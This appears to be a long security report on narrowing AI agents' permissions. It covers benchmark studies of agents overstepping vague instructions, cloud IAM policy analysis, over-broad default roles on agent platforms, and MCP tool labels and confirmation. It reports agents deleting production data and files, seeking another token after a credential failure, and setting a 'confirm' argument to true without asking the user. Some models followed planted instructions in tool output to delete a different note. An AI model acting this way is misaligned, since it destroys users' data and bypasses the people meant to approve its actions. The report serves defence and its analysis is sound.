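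To find the causes of harm, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions back to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again, changing one thing each time. They identified at least one cause in 118 sessions. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. A filter that looks for malicious instructions can't catch these mistakes because they don't involve any. Removing the permission an action needs can stop it whether an attacker or a mistake led to it.

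### Vague instructions

A user who doesn't say exactly what to change leaves the agent to guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often this goes wrong. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 kinds of software-operations task, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. For each task, they varied the instruction in three ways:

- how clearly it states the action (four levels)
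- how clearly it identifies the target (four levels)
- whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems (two levels)

This produces 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total. The environment and the correct action stay the same in every version. The agents run without approval prompts, and a program checks what they changed.

The main result is that agents crossed a boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, by changing the wrong object or doing more than necessary. The paper's abstract gives this as a share of runs, but its introduction makes clear that it covers only the runs in which the agent acted. With OpenAI's Codex, for instance, the agent acted correctly in 15.5% of all runs and overstepped in 32.6%, and in the rest it took no action. Its rate among the runs in which it acted is therefore

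32.6 ÷ (15.5 + 32.6) = 67.8%

The five combinations of agent and model overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all their runs. Neither range predicts how often agents overstep at work, because the researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague.

When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when several objects fitted the description equally well. Vagueness about the action lowered the rate less. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), so an administrator who gives an agent broad access can't count on it to be more careful with production.

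Narrower permissions would prevent only some of these mistakes. If an agent can't change production, a guess that targets production will fail. But if a user asks it to delete "the old branch" and three branches fit, the agent needs permission to delete a branch, and nobody can limit that permission to the right one without knowing which one the user meant. Asking the user would help more here. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in 44.5% of runs, while OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%.

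### What narrower permissions prevent and what they cost

Wang and colleagues ran 62 of their replications again with defences taken from incident reports or from the vendors' own fixes. Adding up their counts for the five models gives these totals:

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 13% |
| Checks at the tool layer | 26 of 730 | 4% |
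| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | 0% |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 0% |

The row for tool-layer checks is the closest to a test of narrower permissions, but it combines limited-scope credentials with lists of allowed and forbidden actions and with spending caps. The researchers don't give a separate figure for the credentials, so readers can't tell how much of the benefit came from them. Each row also covers a different set of replications, which makes small differences between rows hard to interpret.

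The types of check in that row probably differ in strength. Some recognise an action only by its form, such as the wording of a command, and Wang and colleagues found these weaker. A limit on the credential doesn't have this weakness.

Confirmation got its perfect result in the table with a simulated user who approved only actions the task had asked for. Real users are probably less careful, given how rarely they refuse a permission prompt in Claude Code.

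Safety measures also have a cost if agents finish less work. Wang and colleagues counted completed tasks with and without confirmation:

| Model | No defence | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
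| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

With confirmation, task completion fell for GPT-5.6-luna and rose for the other four models. The rise is probably because the 27 sessions with confirmation involved easier tasks, not because confirmation improves agents' work. The fall for GPT-5.6-luna may be a real effect, because an agent can get stuck waiting for an answer, or the user may refuse a step that the task needs. With tool-layer checks, GPT-5.6-luna completed 57 of 120 tasks (48%), which shows no sign of a large drop in completion. But this comparison also mixes different tasks, and it covers only one model.

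How difficult and disruptive it is to remove permissions probably depends on how precisely an administrator tries to match them to each task. Giving tests their own database removes access to thousands of live records without hindering a developer who is fixing a search feature. Predicting the exact permissions for each request is much harder, as Noyan found. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by separating production from everything else before it attempts anything more precise.

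Narrower permissions could also push agents toward more powerful tools, because they make more calls fail, and failed calls led agents in ToolPrivBench to use such tools. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, because it excludes permission errors. But the agent at PocketOS looked for another token when it had a credential problem, so restricting one credential may accomplish little if a broader one is stored in a nearby file.

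### Better models, clearer tasks and timely warnings

Someone could accept all this evidence and still think a company should spend its effort elsewhere. Reorganising every role and credential may not be worth the trouble if better models rarely make these mistakes, or if users can prevent them with clearer instructions.

The best models make fewer mistakes. In ToolPrivBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was about a twenty-fifth of Qwen3-8B's. In 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five main models caused harm in the main tests. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of those 51 with the same set-up, which suggests that newer models no longer make some well-known errors. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 replications. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same set.

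But differences between the five current models account for only 2% of the variation in harm rates in these tests, while differences between replications account for 75%. Knowing which situation an agent is in is therefore far more useful for predicting whether it will cause harm than knowing which model it runs.

Neither percentage is conclusive. The 75% covers both the task and the environment in each replication, and permissions are only one part of the environment. The 2% would have been larger if the comparison had included older models. The choice of model matters a great deal in ToolPrivBench because it includes much weaker models and its scenarios are similar to each other.

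A model that does well on average can also make the same mistake every time. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex CLI (using GPT-5.6-sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) without approval prompts on ten replications of destructive incidents. In nine of them, neither product caused harm in any session. In the tenth, a replication of Cowork's deletion of iCloud documents, both products destroyed the user's files in all three sessions. An agent without permission to delete could not have done this.

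Some evidence also supports giving clearer instructions. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, on 76 tasks. It took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of tasks without a statement of what the user had authorised, and in none with the statement. In a larger set of tasks that also varied in several other ways, the statement made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points. The harness made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%, although the researchers left out its runs that timed out.

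Timely warnings produced the most striking results. Wang and colleagues chose the replications in which each model caused harm most often, and added a note after every tool output. In the Replit case, the note explained that the tests delete the production database. They then compared several kinds of note and other changes:

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
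| None | 85% to 98% |
| Note of equal length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 in 40 sessions to 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm least often, at a rate of 1 in 40. Some other models caused harm much more often despite the same kind of warning. The researchers examined individual harmful steps and found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had seen the hazard and acted anyway in 22 of 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15 of 49.

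Writing a warning also requires knowing about the hazard. Someone who knows that the tests wipe the production database could write a warning, but could also point the tests at another database, which would protect the records whichever model is used. Warnings are more useful for hazards that nobody can remove, such as a permanent deletion that is part of the job. To restrict permissions, the administrator has to know what the task needs, but doesn't have to foresee how the agent will go wrong.

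These remedies don't exclude each other, and their effects multiply:

harmful actions = runs × share of runs in which the agent attempts one × share of attempts that its permissions allow

Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times a month, and the agent attempts a harmful deletion once in every 1,000 runs. If its permissions allow every attempt, the company has 10 harmful deletions a month. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes would reduce this to 1. Permissions that block four-fifths of the attempts would reduce it to 2. With both, the company can expect one harmful deletion every five months. This assumes that the better model's remaining mistakes are no harder to block than the ones it avoids, which may be optimistic.

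### What the simulations leave out

All these experiments used test environments with invented data and often simulated tools. Real companies have colleagues who notice problems, approval rules, and years of undocumented settings, some of which would prevent harm and some of which would cause it.

Wang and colleagues also relied heavily on language models to build their replications. As a check, they had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the originals. The overall harm rates were almost the same, but only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same result, harm or no harm, in both versions. In seven of the replications that produced harm, the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, so something other than the hazard may have caused part of the measured effect.

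The researchers' headline figure, that 89% of replications reproduced the reported harm, is also generous. It includes 39 successes that came after they switched to older or weaker models, gave agents more turns or restored missing details. In the main tests, the five main models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%.

Twelve replications never produced the harm. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including the cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The public reports of those incidents identify the harmful command but give few details of the conversation and tool outputs that led to it, so Wang and colleagues had to guess the context. As a result, no controlled experiment has shown why an agent would delete a live cloud environment. The argument for narrower access in those incidents is based instead on how cloud services check permissions.

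## Cloud settings that reveal excessive permissions

Cloud services check each request against settings that a reviewer can read before an agent does any damage. The policy on the agent's role is a good place to start.

Suppose a company keeps its monthly sales reports in Amazon S3, a service that stores files in containers called buckets. An agent has to read the reports and summarise them. Somebody in a hurry gave the agent's role this policy:

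```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "RunReportJobs",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["iam:PassRole", "iam:PutRolePolicy"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `Sid` lines are only labels, and AWS ignores them when it checks a request. Someone who skimmed them would think that the agent reads reports and runs jobs. The other lines give it far more access:

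- `s3:*` is a wildcard action. It covers every S3 operation, including deleting files, deleting buckets and changing who can open them.
- `"Resource": "*"` is a wildcard resource. In the first statement it covers every bucket in the account, including any that hold payroll records or backups.
- Neither statement has a `Condition`, so nothing confines the agent to one environment. If staging and production share an account, the agent has the same access to both.
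- `iam:PassRole` lets the agent assign a role to a cloud service, such as a new server, which then acts with that role's permissions. `iam:PutRolePolicy` lets the agent write new permissions into any role in the account, including its own.

Because of `iam:PutRolePolicy`, the rest of the policy barely matters.

AWS sorts every action into one of five classes: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management (Parkinson et al.). An agent that only reads reports should need only List and Read. But the classes are a rough guide, because fetching a stored password counts as Read, and `iam:PassRole` counts as Write even though it can give a service much wider access.

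The agent's instructions mention only reports, but they don't limit what the policy allows it to do. In its guidance on agents, AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use any permission it has. They should therefore choose permissions based on how much damage they would accept, as well as what they want the agent to do.

### How policies combine

A single policy can make an agent look more powerful than it is, or less. The formula (I ∩ B ∩ O) − D gives what an agent can do to a resource that has no policy of its own. Buckets, secrets and many other AWS resources can have one. A program can also add a limit called a session policy when it requests temporary credentials for a role. For a role and a resource in the same account, the rules in AWS (2025) usually come to

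effective permissions = (O ∩ [((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ T]) − D

I still stands for the role's own policies, B for its boundary, O for the organisation-wide limits and D for explicit denials. S is what the session policy allows. R is what the resource's policy allows the role to do, and T is what it allows one named session of that role to do. B allows everything if the role has no boundary, and S allows everything if there is no session policy.

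The formula looks awkward because AWS treats an operation missing from a boundary differently from one that is explicitly denied. If a boundary doesn't mention an operation, it blocks permissions that come from I or R but not those that come from T, whereas an explicit denial blocks all of them. The table applies these rules to the report-reading agent, after an administrator has added a boundary and left the organisation-wide limits open.

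| Operation | Agent's own policy | Boundary | Resource's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sales report | Allows | Allows | Silent | Allowed |
| Delete a sales report | Allows | Silent | Silent | Refused |
| Read the payment system's password | Silent | Silent | Allows the agent's role | Refused |
| Read the payment system's password | Silent | Silent | Allows the agent's session by name | Allowed |
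| Read the security team's logs | Allows | Denies | Allows | Refused |

A reviewer who read only the agent's own policy would get three of the five rows wrong. The policy appears to let the agent delete reports and read the logs, but the agent can't do either. It also doesn't mention the password, which the fourth row shows the agent can read. A resource policy that names an ordinary IAM user works the same way as one that names a session, so the fourth row matters most for agents that have a user account.

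Both mistakes appear in the examples in AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*. A user called Shirley has a policy that allows her to create other users, but her boundary covers only storage, monitoring and servers. The two don't overlap, so she can't do anything. Another user, Nikhil, has a boundary that doesn't mention stored secrets, but he can still read a secret if the policy on that secret names him.

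The same guide describes an administrator called Zhang who can't open any file in S3 but can create a user who can. An agent in Zhang's position would have no S3 permissions of its own but could open the files through an account it created. A reviewer should therefore count the permissions of any identity the agent can create or change as the agent's own.

Organisation-wide limits on what identities can do don't apply to the organisation's management account, according to AWS's documentation on unused permissions. An agent that runs in that account can therefore have permissions that the limits would block in the organisation's other accounts.

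A condition can also make a policy look stricter than it is. When an agent works through one of the MCP servers that AWS manages, the server adds a marker, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, to each request. An administrator can deny deletion whenever the marker is present, without affecting people who use the same role. But AWS warns that an agent that also has a shell can send the same delete request from the command line, where it doesn't carry the marker and the denial doesn't apply. Removing the delete permission from the role would block both routes.

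### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud combines three main types of policy. Allow policies grant roles and deny policies block particular permissions, and resources inherit both from the levels above them. A principal access boundary limits which resources an identity can reach at all. With A for what the allow policies grant, P for what the boundary permits and D for denials, the result is

effective permissions = (A ∩ P) − D

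Each version of the boundary blocks only certain permissions, so an agent may still be able to use other permissions on a resource outside the boundary. A reviewer has to check the version as well as the list of resources.

Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* describes a single command that lists the allow and deny policies on a project and everything above it, so the reviewer doesn't have to open each folder in turn. The list doesn't include allow policies set on individual buckets inside the project, so it may not show all the permissions that apply to the files in them.

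Azure adds together the permissions from all of an identity's roles. According to Microsoft, it checks for a deny assignment first and considers roles only if none applies. Philip (2022), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's help forum, gives the example of a user who has the Reader role on a resource group (a set of related resources) and the Contributor role on the whole subscription that contains it. The Reader role has no effect, because Contributor already allows everything that Reader does and much more, including deletion. If the user were an agent, a reviewer who checked only its role on the resource group would wrongly conclude that it was read-only.

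### The example policy, rewritten

The report-reading agent needs to list the monthly reports and open them. This policy allows only that:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ListMonthlyReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-sales-reports",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "monthly/*" },
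        "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadMonthlyReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-sales-reports/monthly/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The long strings after `Resource` name one bucket and one folder in it. The condition lets the agent open the bucket only while it belongs to the account with the listed number. This also checks the environment, if the company keeps staging and production in separate accounts.

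| What the agent can do | First policy | Rewritten policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read a monthly report | Yes | Yes |
| Delete or overwrite a report | Yes | No |
| Read the payroll bucket | Yes | No |
| Open a bucket in another account | If that bucket's policy also allows it | No |
| Give itself new permissions | Yes | No |

The table assumes that no other policy changes the result. The rewritten policy is longer and takes more work to write, because somebody has to find out where the reports are and which account owns them. It may also be slightly too narrow. If the company encrypts the reports with its own key, the agent's first attempt to open one will fail because it lacks permission to use that key. The administrator can then add permission for that one key, which is much safer than going back to `s3:*`.

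A company that can change the agent's code can instead keep one fairly broad role and attach a session policy each time the agent uses a tool. AWS gives the example of a program that requests a one-hour session limited by a ready-made policy called ReadOnlyAccess. An agent in such a session can't delete anything, whatever the role allows, though it can still read far more than sales reports. The method depends on keeping the role's original credentials away from the agent's other tools, because an agent with a shell might otherwise use them directly, without the session policy.

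### What usage data can show

Cloud providers' tools for finding excessive permissions measure which permissions an account uses rather than which it needs, and they miss some uses. They are still useful in obvious cases, such as an account that has an administrator role but only reads files.

AWS records when an identity last tried to use each service, going back at least 400 days. For some operations, it also records when the identity last used the particular action. AWS notes that the service-level record includes refused attempts, so a recent date doesn't prove that the agent has access. It also notes that the action-level record leaves out `iam:PassRole` and "data events", which are operations on the contents of a resource. In S3, these include reading, writing and deleting individual files, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. Deleting a whole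 bucket is not a data event.

For the agent with the first policy, the action-level record would show that it had never used `iam:PutRolePolicy` or deleted a bucket. The record wouldn't show whether the agent had ever used its permissions to delete reports or pass roles, which are two of the permissions a reviewer would most want to know about.

AWS also turns usage data into warnings. *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes four kinds, for roles, access keys, passwords and individual permissions that nobody has used for 90 days. Security Hub customers can't change that period. AWS can also suggest a smaller policy that keeps only the permissions in use. The warnings come from IAM Access Analyzer, which relies on last-accessed information, according to *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, so it probably has the same gaps.

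AWS also checks again every 24 hours and closes a warning if the identity has started using the permission. If the agent misreads an instruction and uses `iam:PutRolePolicy` for the first time, the warning about that permission may be gone by the next day, even though the agent's need for it hasn't changed. A reviewer should look into warnings that closed without anyone changing a policy.

Google Cloud compares an identity's permissions with those it has used in the past 90 days, then tries to predict which it will need. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, a machine-learning model looks for permissions that people tend to use together. If many users of permissions A and B also use C, the model may keep C for someone who has used only A and B. An agent could therefore keep a permission it needs but rarely uses, such as one for restoring a table after a failed import,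 but it could also keep one that only other people's jobs require.

Google also counts a permission as used when a program only checks whether it has that permission. An agent that checked a long list of its permissions at the start of each job would make them all look used.

The ratings can also understate how much harm a role could do. Google gives its highest rating to roles that open stored data to the public, the next highest to the very broad Owner, Editor and Viewer roles, and a low rating to everything else. A role that allowed an agent to delete every file in a project, backups included, could therefore appear near the bottom of the list. Recommendations for such narrower roles also require a paid security subscription, so an empty list may only mean that the company doesn't subscribe.

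Microsoft says its Defender for Cloud compares assigned permissions with actual use across Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. Devicebase, a site that reposts Microsoft's notices to customers, reports that Defender doesn't classify an identity as inactive in its first 90 days. Defender's recommendations for AWS no longer cover serverless and compute resources, which are common places to run an agent.

| Tool | Period | Important gaps |
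|---|---|---|
| AWS last-accessed information | At least 400 days for services | Operations on individual files, passing on roles, access that comes from a resource's policy |
| AWS unused-access warnings | 90 days in Security Hub | Probably the same gaps; a warning closes after use, needed or not |
| Google Cloud role recommendations | Up to 90 days | Roles with conditions, most roles of accounts that Google manages |
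| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Identities under 90 days old never count as inactive | AWS serverless and compute resources |

All these tools need time to collect data, and an agent created for a six-week project may be finished before any of them has 90 days of it. Google lets administrators shorten the wait to 30 days for project-level roles, but warns that this may make recommendations less accurate. The company could instead read the agent's policy on the first day, when `s3:*` is already visible.

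### Settings that decide whether a deletion is final

If an agent has permission to delete something, other settings determine whether anyone can recover it. These settings have different names in each cloud but work in similar ways.

| Setting | What it does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection | The service refuses to delete a database until somebody turns the setting off | Permission to change the database's settings, or a command inside the database that deletes its tables |
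| Versioning | The service keeps the old copy when somebody deletes or overwrites a file | Permission to delete old versions, or a rule that removes them after a time |
| Locked retention | Nobody can delete a copy before a set date | A weaker mode that lets some users override the lock |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted items stay recoverable for some days | Permission to skip the delay, or a mistake that people notice too late |
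| Backups in a separate account | Credentials for production can't delete the copies | A role in the backup account that production identities can use |

The first policy would defeat several of these protections. Because `s3:*` covers every S3 operation, it includes permission to delete old versions of files and to change how long S3 keeps them. It also includes the special permission that lets a user override an S3 lock in governance mode. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete the locked version until the lock's end date passes. This means the company also can't erase a locked file that it had no right to keep.

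A reviewer should also compare each retention period with how long people take to notice a mistake. Suppose versioning is on, but a rule deletes old versions after 30 days. If an agent overwrites a sales report with the wrong figures and the finance team doesn't check it until the end of the quarter, 45 days later, the correct version will be gone.

Deletion protection can stop deletions made through the cloud provider, like the one at DataTalks.Club, but it doesn't block commands run inside the database. The agent at Replit deleted data with such commands, so deletion protection would not have stopped it.

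Keeping backups in a separate account is the strongest protection against an agent that has too much access in production, because the agent's credentials don't work there. To confirm this, the reviewer has to open the backup account and check who has access. If the backups are encrypted with a key kept in the production account, an agent can still make them unreadable by deleting the key. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before destroying such a key, which gives the company time to cancel the deletion.

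### Age, expiry and sharing of credentials

A policy describes what a credential allows. The credential's own settings show how long it will work and who else may be using it.

An AWS access key works until somebody disables it, while temporary credentials for a role expire, often after an hour. If a temporary credential leaks into a public file, it may expire before a stranger finds it. The short lifetime does little to prevent a quick deletion by the agent, and the agent's software usually renews the credential automatically.

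An account with no warnings about unused access keys may still have risky ones. The warning covers only keys that nobody has used for 90 days, which are easy to remove. A five-year-old key that the agent uses every night never triggers it, even if several other programs have copies of the key. The reviewer therefore needs to know when each key was created as well as when it was last used. Knowing the key's purpose also helps. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, and the token's age would not have revealed that it could delete a database.

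Credentials that work in both staging and production deserve particular attention. The simplest way to find them is to check whether the same role, service account or key appears in the settings of both. AWS notes that developers often let coding agents use the developer's own administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role. It recommends creating separate roles for agents and tagging each one, for example with `Usage: Agent`, so that the company can find them all.

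Sharing can also be indirect. In Google Cloud, a service account from a staging project may have permission to impersonate one in production, which may in turn be able to impersonate others. Google Cloud reports these links as "lateral movement insights" and rates them all low severity. Someone who reviews only the more severe findings could miss an agent's route from staging into production.

### Default roles on hosted agent platforms

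Many companies run agents on a cloud provider's platform and use the role it creates for them instead of writing the first policy themselves. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that two of these default roles were much too broad.

The first was in a toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents on AWS. In its documentation for the toolkit, AWS presents automatic role creation as "Instant Setup" and describes the result as having all the permissions an agent needs to run. Unit 42 found that the role applied to the whole account. An agent that used it could:

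- read and change the stored conversations of every other agent
- download the packaged software of any agent, along with unrelated programs stored in the same registry
- start any other agent
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which have their own roles

The last two make the agent's effective permissions hard to calculate. If a code interpreter's role can delete a database, an agent that can run code in that interpreter may be able to delete it too, even if no policy on the agent's own role grants database access. A reviewer would have to add the permissions of every interpreter and agent it can start to the agent's own.

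These wildcards are also less obvious than those in the example policy, because several come at the end of a longer string, as in `memory/*` or `repository/*`. A search for only those resources written as a lone `*` would miss them.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025, and SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* dates the publication of the findings to 8 April 2026. In response, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes". It told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system" and that customers should write their own. According to SecureW2, AWS has issued no patches. A company that set up an agent before the warning appeared may still be using the broad role, so it should check any role that the toolkit created.

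The second default was in Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that the platform ran agents under a Google-managed service account that could list and read every file in the customer's project. The account could also download private Google software. Its token had scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account had no matching permissions by default, so it couldn't open anyone's mail or documents. A reviewer who looked only at the scopes would have overestimated the agent's access.

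Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses, and changed the deployment process that Unit 42 had tested. It also recommends that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. If customers give that account the Editor role instead, the agent may have more access than it did with Google's default account.

The OECD's AI incident monitor lists this finding as *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). "Exploited" refers to the researchers' own test in a controlled environment, not to an attack on a customer. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells tools that look for over-privileged agents, but readers can confirm how broad the roles were without relying on Unit 42. AWS has conceded that its default doesn't follow least privilege, and Google's documentation lists the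 permissions of its default account.

The default Vertex AI permissions that Unit 42 highlighted allow reading, so the main danger is disclosure. The default AgentCore role also lets an agent change other agents' stored conversations and run code under other roles, so a mistake could do lasting damage.

Another security company, XM Cyber, found that users with few permissions could take control of Google's managed accounts through Vertex AI. ThaiCERT published an official notice about it in January, *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026). Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended".

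Google's tool is unlikely to flag such an account. It makes recommendations for Google-managed service accounts only if they have the Owner, Editor or Viewer role, and the Vertex AI account has a specialised role instead. The console's list of permissions also hides roles that Google grants to its own accounts unless the reviewer ticks a box to include them, so a reviewer who doesn't tick it could read the whole list without seeing the account that the agent runs under.

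## Agent and tool settings that reveal destructive access

A cloud policy shows what an identity may do, but not what kind of program uses that identity. Suppose two agents share a role that can delete a database. One has a single tool that looks up orders, and the other has a shell. Only the agent with the shell can readily use the permission to delete, and a reviewer has to read the agents' settings to see this. Those settings also show which calls run without anyone's approval and which files on a developer's machine an agent can open.

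### Narrow and open-ended tools

A narrow tool performs an operation that its programmer fixed in advance. For example, `read_order` might take an order number and return one row of one table. If the code is sound, no argument from the model can make the tool delete the table.

An open-ended tool, such as `run_sql` or `run_shell`, runs the code passed to it as an argument. The model writes that code during the job, so a reviewer who reads the settings beforehand can't know what the tool will do.

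A tool's list of arguments is more informative than its name. For example, `get_report` is as open-ended as `run_sql` if it takes free-text SQL, even though its name sounds narrow.

A narrow tool can still have too much power. In one ToolPrivBench scenario that Parkinson and colleagues reproduce, an agent has to record an employee's new manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, which notifies people and logs the change. A second tool, `direct_db_manager_override`, changes the same field directly in the database and skips the usual checks. A third tool uses master credentials to change the manager in every company directory at once. These differences are clear from the tool descriptions because the descriptions were written carefully.

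Searching for alarming words misses most destructive tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that flags MCP tools by verbs such as "delete", warnings in the description, labels and confirmation code. They tested it on 40 code repositories in which language models had listed every tool and judged 319 of them destructive. The program did not find 131 of these tools at all, and it flagged only 54 (29%) of the 188 it found. Their definition of "destructive" is broader than this report's because it includes sending messages and moving money.

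### What the MCP labels mean

An MCP server can attach four true-or-false labels, known as annotations, to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no changes to them in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026. The official Python library for that version, from Model Context Protocol, gives these meanings and defaults:

| Label | True | False | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | It may modify it | False |
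| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes | It only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | Repeating it may have a further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | It works in a closed domain, such as its own memory | True |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may be destructive, may do more damage if called again and may interact with external systems. The destructive and idempotent labels matter only for tools that aren't read-only.

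A tool labeled "idempotent" can still cause harm. A deletion tool can correctly have this label because deleting the same file twice has the same effect as deleting it once. Tools labeled `destructiveHint: false` can also take actions that can't be undone. For example, a developer could reasonably give an email tool this label because sending adds a message and removes nothing, even though nobody can recall the message.

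### Why a label from an untrusted server proves nothing

The server's author writes the labels, and the protocol has no step that compares them with the code. An honest author labels a harmless tool read-only. An attacker would put the same label on a tool that deletes files, because some clients skip the approval prompt for read-only tools. Bayes' rule shows how much a reviewer should learn from the label:

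odds of harm after seeing the label = odds before × P(label | harmful) ÷ P(label | harmless)

If 90% of harmless tools and 90% of harmful ones have the label, the ratio is 1 and the label doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart. If the company's own engineers wrote the server and would label 90% of harmless tools but only 5% of harmful ones, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.9, so the label cuts the odds of harm by a factor of 18.

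A reviewer can take a `destructiveHint: true` label seriously whoever wrote it, because an attacker gains little by adding a warning of danger.

The Python library's documentation states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. In practice, according to Model Context Protocol, most clients trust a server simply because a user installed it.

### How many tools have labels, and how many labels are wrong

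Three studies from 2026 counted labels and got very different results:

| Study | Tools counted | Tools with at least one label |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 98,291 on hosted servers | 74.0% |
| Afsar | 2,766 on randomly drawn servers that run locally | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

The highest figure depends heavily on one publisher. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that this publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Without its tools, the labelled share falls to 52.8%. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random, of which 195 started. Of the 194 that offered any tools, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had none. A smaller set of hand-picked servers had more labels, so studies of well-known servers probably overstate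 coverage. The lowest figure comes from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which also found that only 7% of tool descriptions contained any security guidance.

The destructive label is rarely informative even when present. Trofimov and Novikov found it on 65.8% of tools, but most of those were also labelled read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive label that applied, and 3.1% had one that indicated destructive changes.

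There is less evidence on whether the labels are accurate. About 5.4% of the destructive tools that Yao and colleagues' program flagged were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. Including the tools that the program missed raises this to at least 10.6%. Some of these labels may be correct under the protocol's definition, since the researchers count sending a message as destructive. Human annotators also thought that the language models had called a few reversible actions destructive.

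### Who asks before a tool runs

The application around the model can show the user a confirmation prompt before it forwards a tool call. The MCP server can also send a confirmation prompt for the application to display. Yao and colleagues found that in most cases neither does.

One study traced the default settings of 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 kits for building agents). For an ordinary MCP call, 32 had no approval step, including all 16 kits. Seven, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, asked the user for approval. Qwen Code left the decision to a classifier. Codex CLI asked unless the tool's labels described it as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. The destructive label made no difference in any host except Qwen Code and Codex CLI.

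An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server. The study also found 168 tools that ask the user by default before doing something destructive. If the application can't display the question, 30 of these go ahead anyway and another 100 accept a flag that the model can set instead.

The model fills in a tool's arguments, so an argument called `confirm` doesn't ensure that a person has consented, though a reviewer might mistake it for an approval step. In one test, a user asked an agent to delete a note, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm` to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs without asking the user. In the same runs, the list of notes contained planted instructions to delete a different note. DeepSeek never tried to delete that one, but four other inexpensive models did. When the planted instructions didn't mention `confirm`, 127 of those models' 169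 attempts succeeded because the model set it to true anyway.

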